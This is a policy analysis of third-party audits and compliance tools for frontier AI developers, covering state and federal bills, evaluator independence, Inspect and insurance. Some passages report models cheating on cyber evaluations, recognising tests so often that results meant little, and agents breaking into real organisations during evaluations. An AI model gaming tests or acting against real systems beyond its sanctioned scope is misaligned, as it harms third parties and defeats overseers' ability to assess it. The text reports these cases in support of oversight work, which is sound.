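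AI safety suppliers would also have few customers. Engelhard could contradict Chrysler because it also sold to Ford, General Motors and six foreign manufacturers. Thomas expects a regulatory body for frontier AI to have perhaps a dozen members, so an evaluator that angered one of them might lose a large share of its income.

Developers are also less likely than DuPont to welcome a ban on their main product. DuPont had a more profitable replacement for CFCs, while a company forbidden to train its next model has nothing comparable to sell. A developer that already has good monitoring tools has a commercial reason to support a rule requiring them, but not to support a limit on training. Fear of the technology or of a rival might still persuade it to support one.

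The AI industry's divisions are a more hopeful sign. Anthropic and OpenAI already disagree with other companies about regulation, as General Motors did with Ford and Chrysler. But AI evaluators still have no agreed standard like grams per mile for car emissions. When the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed people who audit AI systems, several suggested that their own organisation was best placed to write one.

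## Independent audits and who would carry them out

An outsider can check whether a developer has kept its promises even if evaluators don't agree on how to measure a model's danger. Illinois will require that check from 2028, and California is setting up a register of people qualified to do it. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would also judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough, which few organisations could do today.

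### How an audit works

A developer might promise in its published framework that, before release, it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and that no more than 50 employees will be able to copy a model's weights. The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, such as whether the audit covers models that only employees use. They also need a standard for the audit, which here is the framework.

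The auditor then asks for test results, release dates, computer logs and interviews with staff. The company may insist that the auditor read sensitive files on its premises and take no copies. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. If nobody wrote down a decision, an auditor who arrives a year later can't check it.

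A log may contain thousands of entries, so the auditor usually takes a sample. If 5 per cent of entries break the rules, a random sample of 60 has about a 5 per cent chance of missing all of them (0.95^60). If only 1 per cent do, the chance rises to 55 per cent. Sampling catches repeated carelessness much better than a single serious lapse, so the auditor also has to examine each of the riskiest decisions.

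Suppose the auditor finds that the company ran every test but released one model two days before the results came in. The auditor writes this in a report, and the company publishes a version that leaves out company secrets. Depending on the law, officials might then fine the company, order it to fix the problem or do nothing.

All of this describes a compliance audit, which checks whether a company followed its own plan. If the plan called for testing a model with only ten easy biology questions, a company that asked all ten would pass. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor decides whether ten questions are enough and whether the safeguards match the danger. That is more useful to the public but much harder. Compliance audits alone can make plans worse, because a company can lower its risk of a bad finding by promising less.

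### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, and it otherwise closely follows California's and New York's laws. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

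Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether a developer has met the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. Auditors need no licence, but they must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Their report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

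State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the redactions the act permits in their copy too, so they might need other legal powers to read all of it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer commits a violation if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework, but not if it ignores an auditor's recommendations.

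The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little history to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. According to FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI supported the bill, while the audits remained contentious among some industry groups.

### California: auditors without compulsory customers

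State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally offered legal protection to developers who chose to have their models certified by private bodies approved by the attorney general. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the developer of a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the person suing could have rebutted this with evidence. This was the safe harbour that AI Now opposed.

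The presumption is missing from the later versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By January 2026 the bill would instead have created a state commission and independent verification organizations (IVOs). California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the nonprofit Fathom as the bill's source. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a later version with two kinds of audit, one that checked compliance with state law and another that measured a model against an "advanced safety standard".

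On 24 August legislators removed the commission and the state's role in writing such standards. They also made clear that no company has to hire an IVO. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed these changes but still called a state system for IVOs premature. It had supported the June federal draft, which made IVOs compulsory for large developers, so it could evidently accept mandatory checks in a national law that displaced state laws.

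Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of independent verification organizations (IVOs), with advice from working groups. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An early version included a 12-month bar on auditors taking jobs at companies they had audited, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025).

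OpenAI endorsed both bills, but only after they had passed. California will now approve auditors, but no frontier developer has to hire them. Illinois may create demand for these auditors, since its audit requirement covers the same large companies and California's approval would be useful evidence of competence.

### The FRONTIER Act: licensed judges of adequacy

The FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in the autumn, sorts developers by size. Every frontier developer would publish basic reports and disclose incidents. "Large" developers would also need a yearly compliance audit, on nearly the same terms as in Illinois. Only "very large" ones would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

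The June draft would have gone further by having IVOs check both compliance and adequacy, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and by requiring every frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue to have one. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* complained of an "aggressive auditing regime". The July bill kept the requirement only for companies above much higher thresholds.

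| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, large | FRONTIER Act, very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a check | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Nobody | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the checker judges | Compliance | Compliance or risk, if a company asks | Compliance | Adequacy, as well as compliance |
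| How often | Yearly | When a company asks | Yearly | Adequacy at least every six months |
| Who may do it | A competent outsider | Registered auditors and state-designated IVOs | A competent outsider | A federally licensed IVO for adequacy |
| Shield for developers in lawsuits | None | None in the final version | None | None |

The U.S. House bill would require an IVO to send its report to the new under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold it. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to decide whether that response was adequate. The assessment would include models the developer uses internally. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

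But the bill sets no fine for a developer that rejects an IVO's advice about a serious danger that is not yet imminent. Its fines cover violations such as failing to hire an IVO or denying it access. Fathom (2026) supported the bill but asked for stronger powers to make companies address such dangers early. The under secretary's minimum standards for frameworks might help, depending on how strict they were.

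IVOs would also have to apply a difficult test, under which precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion (both figures are invented). The model passes only if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 per cent, but no existing evaluation can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one. The test also lets benefits to a developer and its customers offset danger to other people.

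None of these texts still contains a safe harbour for developers. Illinois lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, but its act doesn't change people's existing rights to sue. The FRONTIER Act would protect the IVOs instead. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

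Without some liability protection, a small assessor could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar claim. But protection this broad leaves a careless IVO with little to lose except its licence. The under secretary would have to revoke that licence if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives an IVO a good reason to report problems in writing.

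### Four ways to organise the checking

The FRONTIER Act's licensed market resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Anthropic's Jack Clark in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Fathom makes the same case for competing verifiers, arguing that a law that requires one testing method will fall behind the technology, while a licensed verifier can change its methods and can lose its licence if they fail.

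Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose certification by an authorised private body, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. SB 813 originally offered a similar exchange, though its presumption was weaker than full protection. Ball's design could attract developers that would fight a mandate, but people injured by a customer's misuse of a model would lose the right to sue its developer.

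Thomas proposes a body like FINRA, with compulsory membership, in which developers would regulate one another under a public agency. The members would know the technology, and each would have a reason to expose a rival's shortcuts. But they would also all want rules that are cheap to follow, and a group this small could easily agree to keep them that way.

The fourth option is government review. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A public reviewer doesn't need to please a client, and in Europe the AI Office can already order a developer to give it access. But agencies struggle to match developers' salaries, and a new president can quickly change their priorities.

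The strongest combination of these designs would be compulsory private assessment and a public body that can repeat the tests. The FRONTIER Act goes some way towards this, since the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding. But the office would still depend on licensed IVOs for these assessments unless it hired its own testers.

### Who could do the work now

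Private evaluators know the most about frontier models, but they are small. One of them, METR, relies mainly on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, so it is more financially independent than a paid auditor, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still has to ask developers for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could refuse next time.

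Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive the people supervising them. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the advice and later released a version it said it had improved. Apollo was candid and Anthropic was open about the advice, but Anthropic alone decided whether to release the model. Apollo has also done joint research with OpenAI, which may improve its access and knowledge but make it less independent.

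The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI senior policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants to develop standards for frontier audits but does not plan to sell audits itself. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. That goal is about 0.1 per cent of the AI spending that makes a developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. Some of AVERI's donors work or have worked for frontier developers.

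Fathom designs and promotes verification systems but doesn't test models. Its advice on how to run this market is informed but not impartial, because its reputation depends on the idea succeeding.

Government institutes have more money and can handle classified information. The UK's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year and tests some models before release, by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also depends largely on voluntary access. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts above the usual federal scale, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act does not include that funding, although its sponsors split the draft into several bills. Europe's AI Office has the strongest powers but only a small safety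 unit.

Compliance audits need fewer scarce specialists. A large accounting firm already knows how to check records and controls, and could meet Illinois's test of competence by contracting with specialists. But such firms also sell consulting, and it isn't clear that the act's ban on a "financial interest" would stop one from auditing a client it also advised. Adequacy assessments are much harder to staff, because each IVO would have to follow a very large developer's work throughout the year, and developers most want to hire the people best able to do that.

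### Evaluations that reached real companies

Evaluators can also cause harm. In a cybersecurity evaluation, a model attacks practice targets on a network that should be cut off from the outside world. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic ran some of the evaluations with Irregular, an AI security contractor.

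The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were also being tested, but internally. Neither in-house teams nor hired specialists had reliably contained the models. Tests for dangerous abilities work best when the model tries hard, so a more thorough audit can be riskier than a superficial one.

Illinois's act lets a developer impose security rules to protect its secrets from the auditor, but it sets no rules to protect other companies from the auditor's tests. The break-ins might also have gone unreported to Illinois, because the state requires a report of a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control within 72 hours.

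That bill would also make IVOs responsible for their subcontractors, but a contractor that a developer hired for its own tests would not need a licence. The immunity clause covers losses from a catastrophic risk, so an IVO could be sued if its careless test damaged one company but might be immune if the test caused a billion-dollar disaster.

Regulators could fix much of this through licensing. They could require evaluators to prove before each run that the test network is isolated, record all traffic leaving it, have someone ready to stop the model, and warn any organisation the model reaches. These precautions require money and attention but no new science, so the immaturity of AI evaluation does not justify omitting them.

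### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under both Illinois's act and the FRONTIER Act, the developer pays its auditor. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out that a very large developer could hire a licensed IVO of its choice. Credit-rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement before the 2008 crash.

Supporters can point to several safeguards. Both texts forbid developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the findings. The FRONTIER Act would also require IVOs to disclose their funding sources, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

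None of these removes an auditor's strongest reason to be lenient, which is the hope of being rehired next year. Anthropic's proposal to rate and assign evaluators would address this more directly. Illinois already has a way to pay for it, since large developers must share the cost of administering the act. The state could collect audit fees the same way, choose the auditor itself and appoint it for several years. Developers would probably object to losing the choice, and officials could choose badly, but an auditor would no longer have to worry about losing business after a critical report.

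### A shortage that favours the largest firms

Amuse on X, a newsletter that wants a single national law, compares the FRONTIER Act to a rule under which only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. It argues that if assessors are that scarce, the shortage has the same effect as a ban. Rich developers could reserve the available assessors, leaving newcomers to wait.

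The bill's tiers address much of this objection, as the newsletter partly acknowledges. A start-up would never need an IVO, and the very large category includes only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Developers also don't need an IVO's approval to release a model, so waiting for an assessment would not by itself delay a launch.

The deadline is a problem, though. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the under secretary licensing the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement". Licensing an IVO with room for only one client would start that year for every very large developer. A company that couldn't find an IVO could face fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A year of maximum fines would equal 0.7 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but about 22 per cent of average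 annual revenue for one that has only just reached $5 billion over three years.

Congress could solve this by starting the duty only when IVOs have enough capacity to assess every covered company, or by excusing a developer that has tried and failed to hire one. The GAO's yearly report on the market could supply the evidence. Lowering the licensing standards would end a shortage, but the public would learn little from the resulting assessments.

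### Immature standards

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts but not for frontier AI safety. BSA's complaint that California acted too early therefore has some merit.

This objection has less force against compliance audits, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran a test before a release without knowing whether the test was a good one. It is much stronger against adequacy assessments. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because the model recognised tests so often that the results would have meant little without much more work. This was an honest answer, and the FRONTIER Act would allow something like it, since an IVO must describe any limits on its ability to assess a developer,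 but such an answer would not tell officials whether to let the model run.

Fathom argues that competition among independent verification organizations (IVOs) will improve their methods. That would work if buyers could tell which methods were best, but catastrophes are too rare to show them, and most developers would prefer a lenient assessor to a perceptive one. The government would need to help, for example by hiding a known flaw in a model and checking which IVOs find it.

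Waiting for mature standards also has a drawback, because auditors learn largely by auditing. In the 1930s, American law made audits compulsory for companies selling shares to the public, but accountants did not adopt their generally accepted auditing standards until 1948. In between, McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, was found to have listed millions of dollars of inventory that did not exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork but never visited the warehouses. After the scandal, auditors began to inspect inventory in person. Learning from such mistakes is acceptable when AI auditors check a company's records, but not when a government relies on their judgement that a dangerous model is safe.

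## Tools that make rules cheaper to follow and easier to check

Software can do some of the work that there are too few auditors to do. Supporters of regulation hope it will also protect the rules politically, by making it harder for opponents to argue that compliance costs too much or that nobody knows how to comply. Both arguments have hurt rules before. Colorado's employers objected to the cost of the state's AI act, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late.

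### Shared evaluation software

In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. A researcher supplies the tasks, decides what the model may use to solve them and chooses how to score the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks on one or more models and logs every step, so another team can repeat the test. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made tests, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The playbook itself, published in June 2026, explains the rest of the institute's equipment and how to isolate a model during a test.

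Inspect is the most mature tool in this section. More than 240 people have contributed to its code, and METR has built its own testing platform on it. Apollo Research replaced its in-house software with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work (*Apollo is adopting Inspect*). Even so, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) was still labeled "beta" in May 2026.

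Inspect would be most directly useful under the EU's AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers can hardly call this impossible when free software for it exists. But Inspect standardises only how a test is run, so someone still has to decide which dangers to test for and what score is too high.

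Good software also doesn't guarantee a good result. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute tightened its security and said in October that work remained. When many evaluators use the same software, a repair like this helps them all, but until someone makes it, they may all have the same weakness.

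### Automated compliance

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI agents will take over much of the work that regulation creates. Agents could run safety tests, write up the results, watch for security incidents, file reports and follow changes in the law. O'Keefe and Frazier agree on this even though they say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI.

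Software companies already sell early versions of these tools. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) describes a "compliance dashboard" that collects data from a company as it works and automatically writes a report on whether the company is following a law such as the AI Act. Dashboards best suit documentation duties, such as SB 53's transparency reports or the technical documentation and training-data summaries listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

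*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that manual compliance will become unsustainable, but it still calls automated compliance a new research domain, and O'Keefe and Frazier advise scepticism about vendors' claims. A dashboard also can't correct inaccurate data that a company enters. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* notes that companies commonly give regulators inaccurate or outdated data, and that many agencies lack the staff to pursue them. Automation could help those agencies check reports, but it also makes misleading reports cheaper to produce.

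Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects AI to drive compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain, because some duties need human testers, guards at a data centre or time. Frontier developers mind delay more than paperwork, and even perfect software would not shorten the waiting period that Amodei has proposed.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

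O'Keefe and Frazier's most original proposal is the "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a legal duty until software can do most of the work of complying. Their example is a bill that would fine people for exporting a model's weights without permission if the model substantially helps an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would apply only to models trained with more than $10 million of computing power. Human experts now do much of the testing for this danger, and a small developer might not be able to afford that testing.

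The duty would begin one month after the commerce secretary found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to be available to every covered company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model, and produce a summary that a person could review. It could wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of harmless models and miss at most 1 per cent of dangerous ones. All these numbers are placeholders.

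A test with a 1 per cent error rate would still raise many false alarms if few models were dangerous. If 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the test would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so half of its alarms would be false. The secretary would also struggle to confirm the error rate. To be 95 per cent sure that a test misses fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models, an official would need about 300 models already known to be dangerous and would have to see the test catch every one (0.99^299 is roughly 0.05).

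The trigger would reassure people who fear premature rules and give software companies reason to expect a market. Its main danger, which O'Keefe and Frazier concede, is that the harmful capability could arrive before the test. It also carries a political danger. Under their sample wording, a commerce secretary who disliked the law could decline to certify any test, and the developers best placed to build one might prefer not to do so.

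EU legislators faced a similar choice over the high-risk rules and chose fixed dates instead of waiting for standards to be finished. The trigger in California's 1963 car exhaust law did work, but independent suppliers wanted to sell the devices that activated it. A trigger for AI would be safer if the duty began by a final date even when the trigger had not been met, and if the president did not control the certifying body.

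### What automation would save

In this invented example, a law costs every company $2 million a year, whatever its size. Documents, routine tests and monitoring account for $1.4 million, and work that software can't do accounts for the other $600,000. Automation then cuts the $1.4 million to $400,000, including the price of the software. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue.

| Yearly cost | Firm with $50 million in revenue | Firm with $5 billion in revenue |
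|---|---|---|
| Before automation: $2 million | 4% | 0.04% |
| After automation: $1 million | 2% | 0.02% |
| If the software's work were free: $600,000 | 1.2% | 0.012% |

Each firm saves $1 million, which matters a great deal to the smaller firm but hardly at all to the larger one. Relative to its size, the smaller firm's burden is still 100 times as heavy, so automation only partly answers the complaint about start-ups.

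The saving would also let legislators cover smaller developers. If they wanted no company to spend more than 1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, they would have to exempt firms with revenue below $200 million without automation, but only those below $100 million with it. This could matter if developers learn to build dangerous models with less money.

The example exaggerates the burden of current frontier laws, because the states' revenue thresholds exempt the smaller firm from the main duties. The FRONTIER Act could cover a company slightly larger than that firm, but only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Compliance at $2 million a year would add about 0.6 per cent to that spending.

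Testing could become more expensive. The UK institute and the security company Irregular found that evaluators must let recent models use a lot of computing to find out what the models can do in a cyberattack. Automation saves staff time but doesn't remove the cost of that computing. The institute has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once its estimate is precise enough, which should save some of the cost.

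### Secure access for auditors

Developers often object that an outside auditor could leak their secrets. The simplest answer is a supervised room or a logged account in which an auditor can read files and question a model but can't copy either. More elaborate methods rely on cryptography, such as multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, note that government agencies have used such techniques to collaborate, and hospitals have used related ones.

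Developers build most of the access systems for their own models, though the UK institute's playbook covers one component, a layer between researchers and model providers that records what the researchers do. The simpler methods already work when a developer cooperates, as Anthropic did when it let METR examine internal data. Cryptographic audits of frontier models are much less developed. Yew and Judge also cite research by Ojewale and colleagues, which found that AI audit tools fall short on access to information, regulatory guidance and technical standards.

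These systems would be useful for the audits that Illinois requires from 2028, and when the European AI Office uses its power to examine models. They make it harder to argue that access must mean exposure, but they don't give anyone a right of access. Groves and colleagues call an assessor with a contract "second-party" and one without a contract "third-party". Even with an excellent system, a second-party assessor sees only what the client has agreed to show. The developer might also connect the auditor to a safer version of the model than the one its customers use. A digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, would reveal the switch if someone other than the developer could check it.

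### Incident reporting

Once someone has noticed an incident, reporting it to the authorities is easy to automate. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Software could fill in this form and its equivalents in other states from a single record, and apply the shortest deadline. That weakens the argument against a patchwork of state laws when those laws differ only in their forms and deadlines. It doesn't help when two laws define an incident differently, because a person still has to judge whether the event counts.

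Noticing problems is harder, and EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen doubted that companies always did. Developers run monitors that search agents' activity for warning signs, and the UK institute has attacked several of these monitors to find their weaknesses. It published early lessons in July 2026 and said open problems remained. It has also released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work through very long records.

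Weak monitoring can delay a company's legal duty to report an incident. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the incident is discovered, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. If a company detects a reportable incident on 1 March, the day it happens, the report is due by 16 March. A company that doesn't read its logs until 20 March has until 4 April. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* quotes the EU's duty to report "without undue delay", which doesn't specify how hard a developer must look for incidents. Legislators could remove the advantage of weak monitoring by requiring companies to monitor as well as report, as OpenAI proposed after the Hugging Face breach.

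SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so the state does not have to rely entirely on a developer's own monitor. Officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government.

### Companies that sell safety

Nonprofits and government institutes have done much of the best evaluation work, but their funding is limited and sometimes ends suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying for AI safety projects within days. A company can raise money from investors, offer its engineers shares and keep going when one backer loses interest. It also learns quickly from customers whether its product works, whereas a research group can spend years on a tool that no developer adopts.

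Such a company would also benefit from keeping the rules in place, as Engelhard did with car emissions limits, and could point to its customers to show that compliance was practical. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people in AI assurance, the business of checking and vouching for AI systems. The interviewees expected regulation and market demand to drive the profession's growth.

Customers, however, buy protection for themselves. A bank will pay to stop its chatbot leaking account details, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help somebody make a weapon, since other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose a monitoring company earns $20 million from ordinary businesses and $2 million from frontier developers (invented figures). Its managers will build what the businesses want, and its lobbyists will defend the rules that make businesses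 buy its products but may have little to say about laws for frontier developers.

Groves and colleagues recommend that training and standards show how assurance supports clients' business priorities as well as accountability. This is sensible advice for finding customers when the law doesn't require assurance, but the two aims can conflict when an honest finding would delay a sale. Critics usually cite OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a commercial arm in 2019, as an example of a company putting commerce ahead of its safety mission. One case doesn't prove that every company with a safety mission will do the same, and nonprofits also shape their work to please funders. Commercial firms are likely to be most useful in monitoring, security and paperwork, where a customer can tell whether the product works. They are less suited to judging whether a model is safe enough, for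 the same reasons that credit ratings failed.

### Insurance as a source of demand

Insurers might make developers buy safety tools even where no law does, so demand for the tools could survive the repeal of a safety law. An insurer that expected to pay for a developer's accidents could require monitoring and outside tests, or charge less to companies that had them. American fire insurers set a precedent when they backed the laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories and tested electrical products for fire risk.

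However, a legal shield like the one proposed in Illinois's SB 3444 would remove much of an insurer's reason to check a developer, because a developer that nobody can sue needs little liability insurance.

Insurance also works poorly for the largest risks. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes. One faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Insurers also have a financial incentive to prevent only the losses they would have to cover. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 million, but an insurer whose policy capped payouts at $500 million would expect to pay only $5 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 million on preventing the accident, even though the public would benefit.

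Congress dealt with such limits in 1957 by capping the liability of nuclear operators and promising public money above what private insurers would cover. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a paper by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that draws on cybersecurity to argue that liability will be an inadequate way to regulate AI safety. Insurance looks more promising for ordinary failures, such as leaked data or a runaway agent that damages a customer's files. Tools that companies buy to manage those risks might also catch some early signs of worse ones.

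### Tools offered in place of rules

Yew and Judge argue that companies use safety technology to reduce what the law can require of them. They borrow the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing programs designed to get around copyright law. Technology can help a company avoid an existing rule or influence the rules legislators write next.

Their best example of avoidance is Google's 2021 comment on the draft AI Act. Google wanted the EU to prioritize privacy technologies such as federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. It said that developers of some of these systems could not show compliance with the Act's dataset requirements or give officials direct access to the data. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for such technology. But Google had used a privacy measure as an argument against inspection, even though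 related methods could let an inspector check data without copying it.

Yew and Judge cite evaluations as an example of how companies influence future rules. Companies described their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, yet OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024 called the science "nascent" when discussing what governments should do. These positions can be consistent, since a test can be good enough to guide a company but too uncertain to justify a fine. That uncertainty is a reason to keep penalties for bad scores light, but it doesn't justify letting developers keep the scores private. Both companies have since asked for mandatory audits, so the criticism fits their earlier conduct better than their positions in late 2026.

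Yew and Judge mostly show how companies could use the technologies against regulation. They do not measure how often a law changed as a result, or claim that the technologies fail to protect people. Their argument gives reason to ask of any tool whether outsiders can examine its methods, whether the public sees the results, and whether someone other than the developer controls it.

| Tool | Open methods | Public results | Control |
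|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Yes | Often withheld when the UK institute tests a company's model | The institute maintains it; anyone can run it |
| Compliance dashboard | Depends on the seller | Only what the law makes the company publish | The company and its supplier |
| Auditor access in Illinois | No agreed method | A summary and a redacted report | The developer can set security rules |
| Incident reports in California | The law lists the contents | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | The developer reports; the public can too |

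Open methods are the easiest condition to meet but the least useful alone. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) credits Inspect's open code with building trust, because independent researchers can review it. But a developer can run Inspect in private, publish only its best scores and say they came from a government tool. Yew and Judge point out that the institute often cites security and intellectual property as reasons not to disclose its results or whether a company acted on them.

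Control over an evaluation matters most when the result is inconvenient for the company. Anthropic, for example, could have kept Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 secret. If a law had required publication and let a public body repeat the test, the same evaluation would have supported a rule. Without such a law, a company can use even an excellent evaluation to argue that it needs no supervision.

Publishing the tests in full would be a mistake, though, because developers could train their models to pass them. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could use an automated test for pathogen engineering to train a model to be better at it. A public body could instead publish how a test works and how each model scored, but keep the questions secret.
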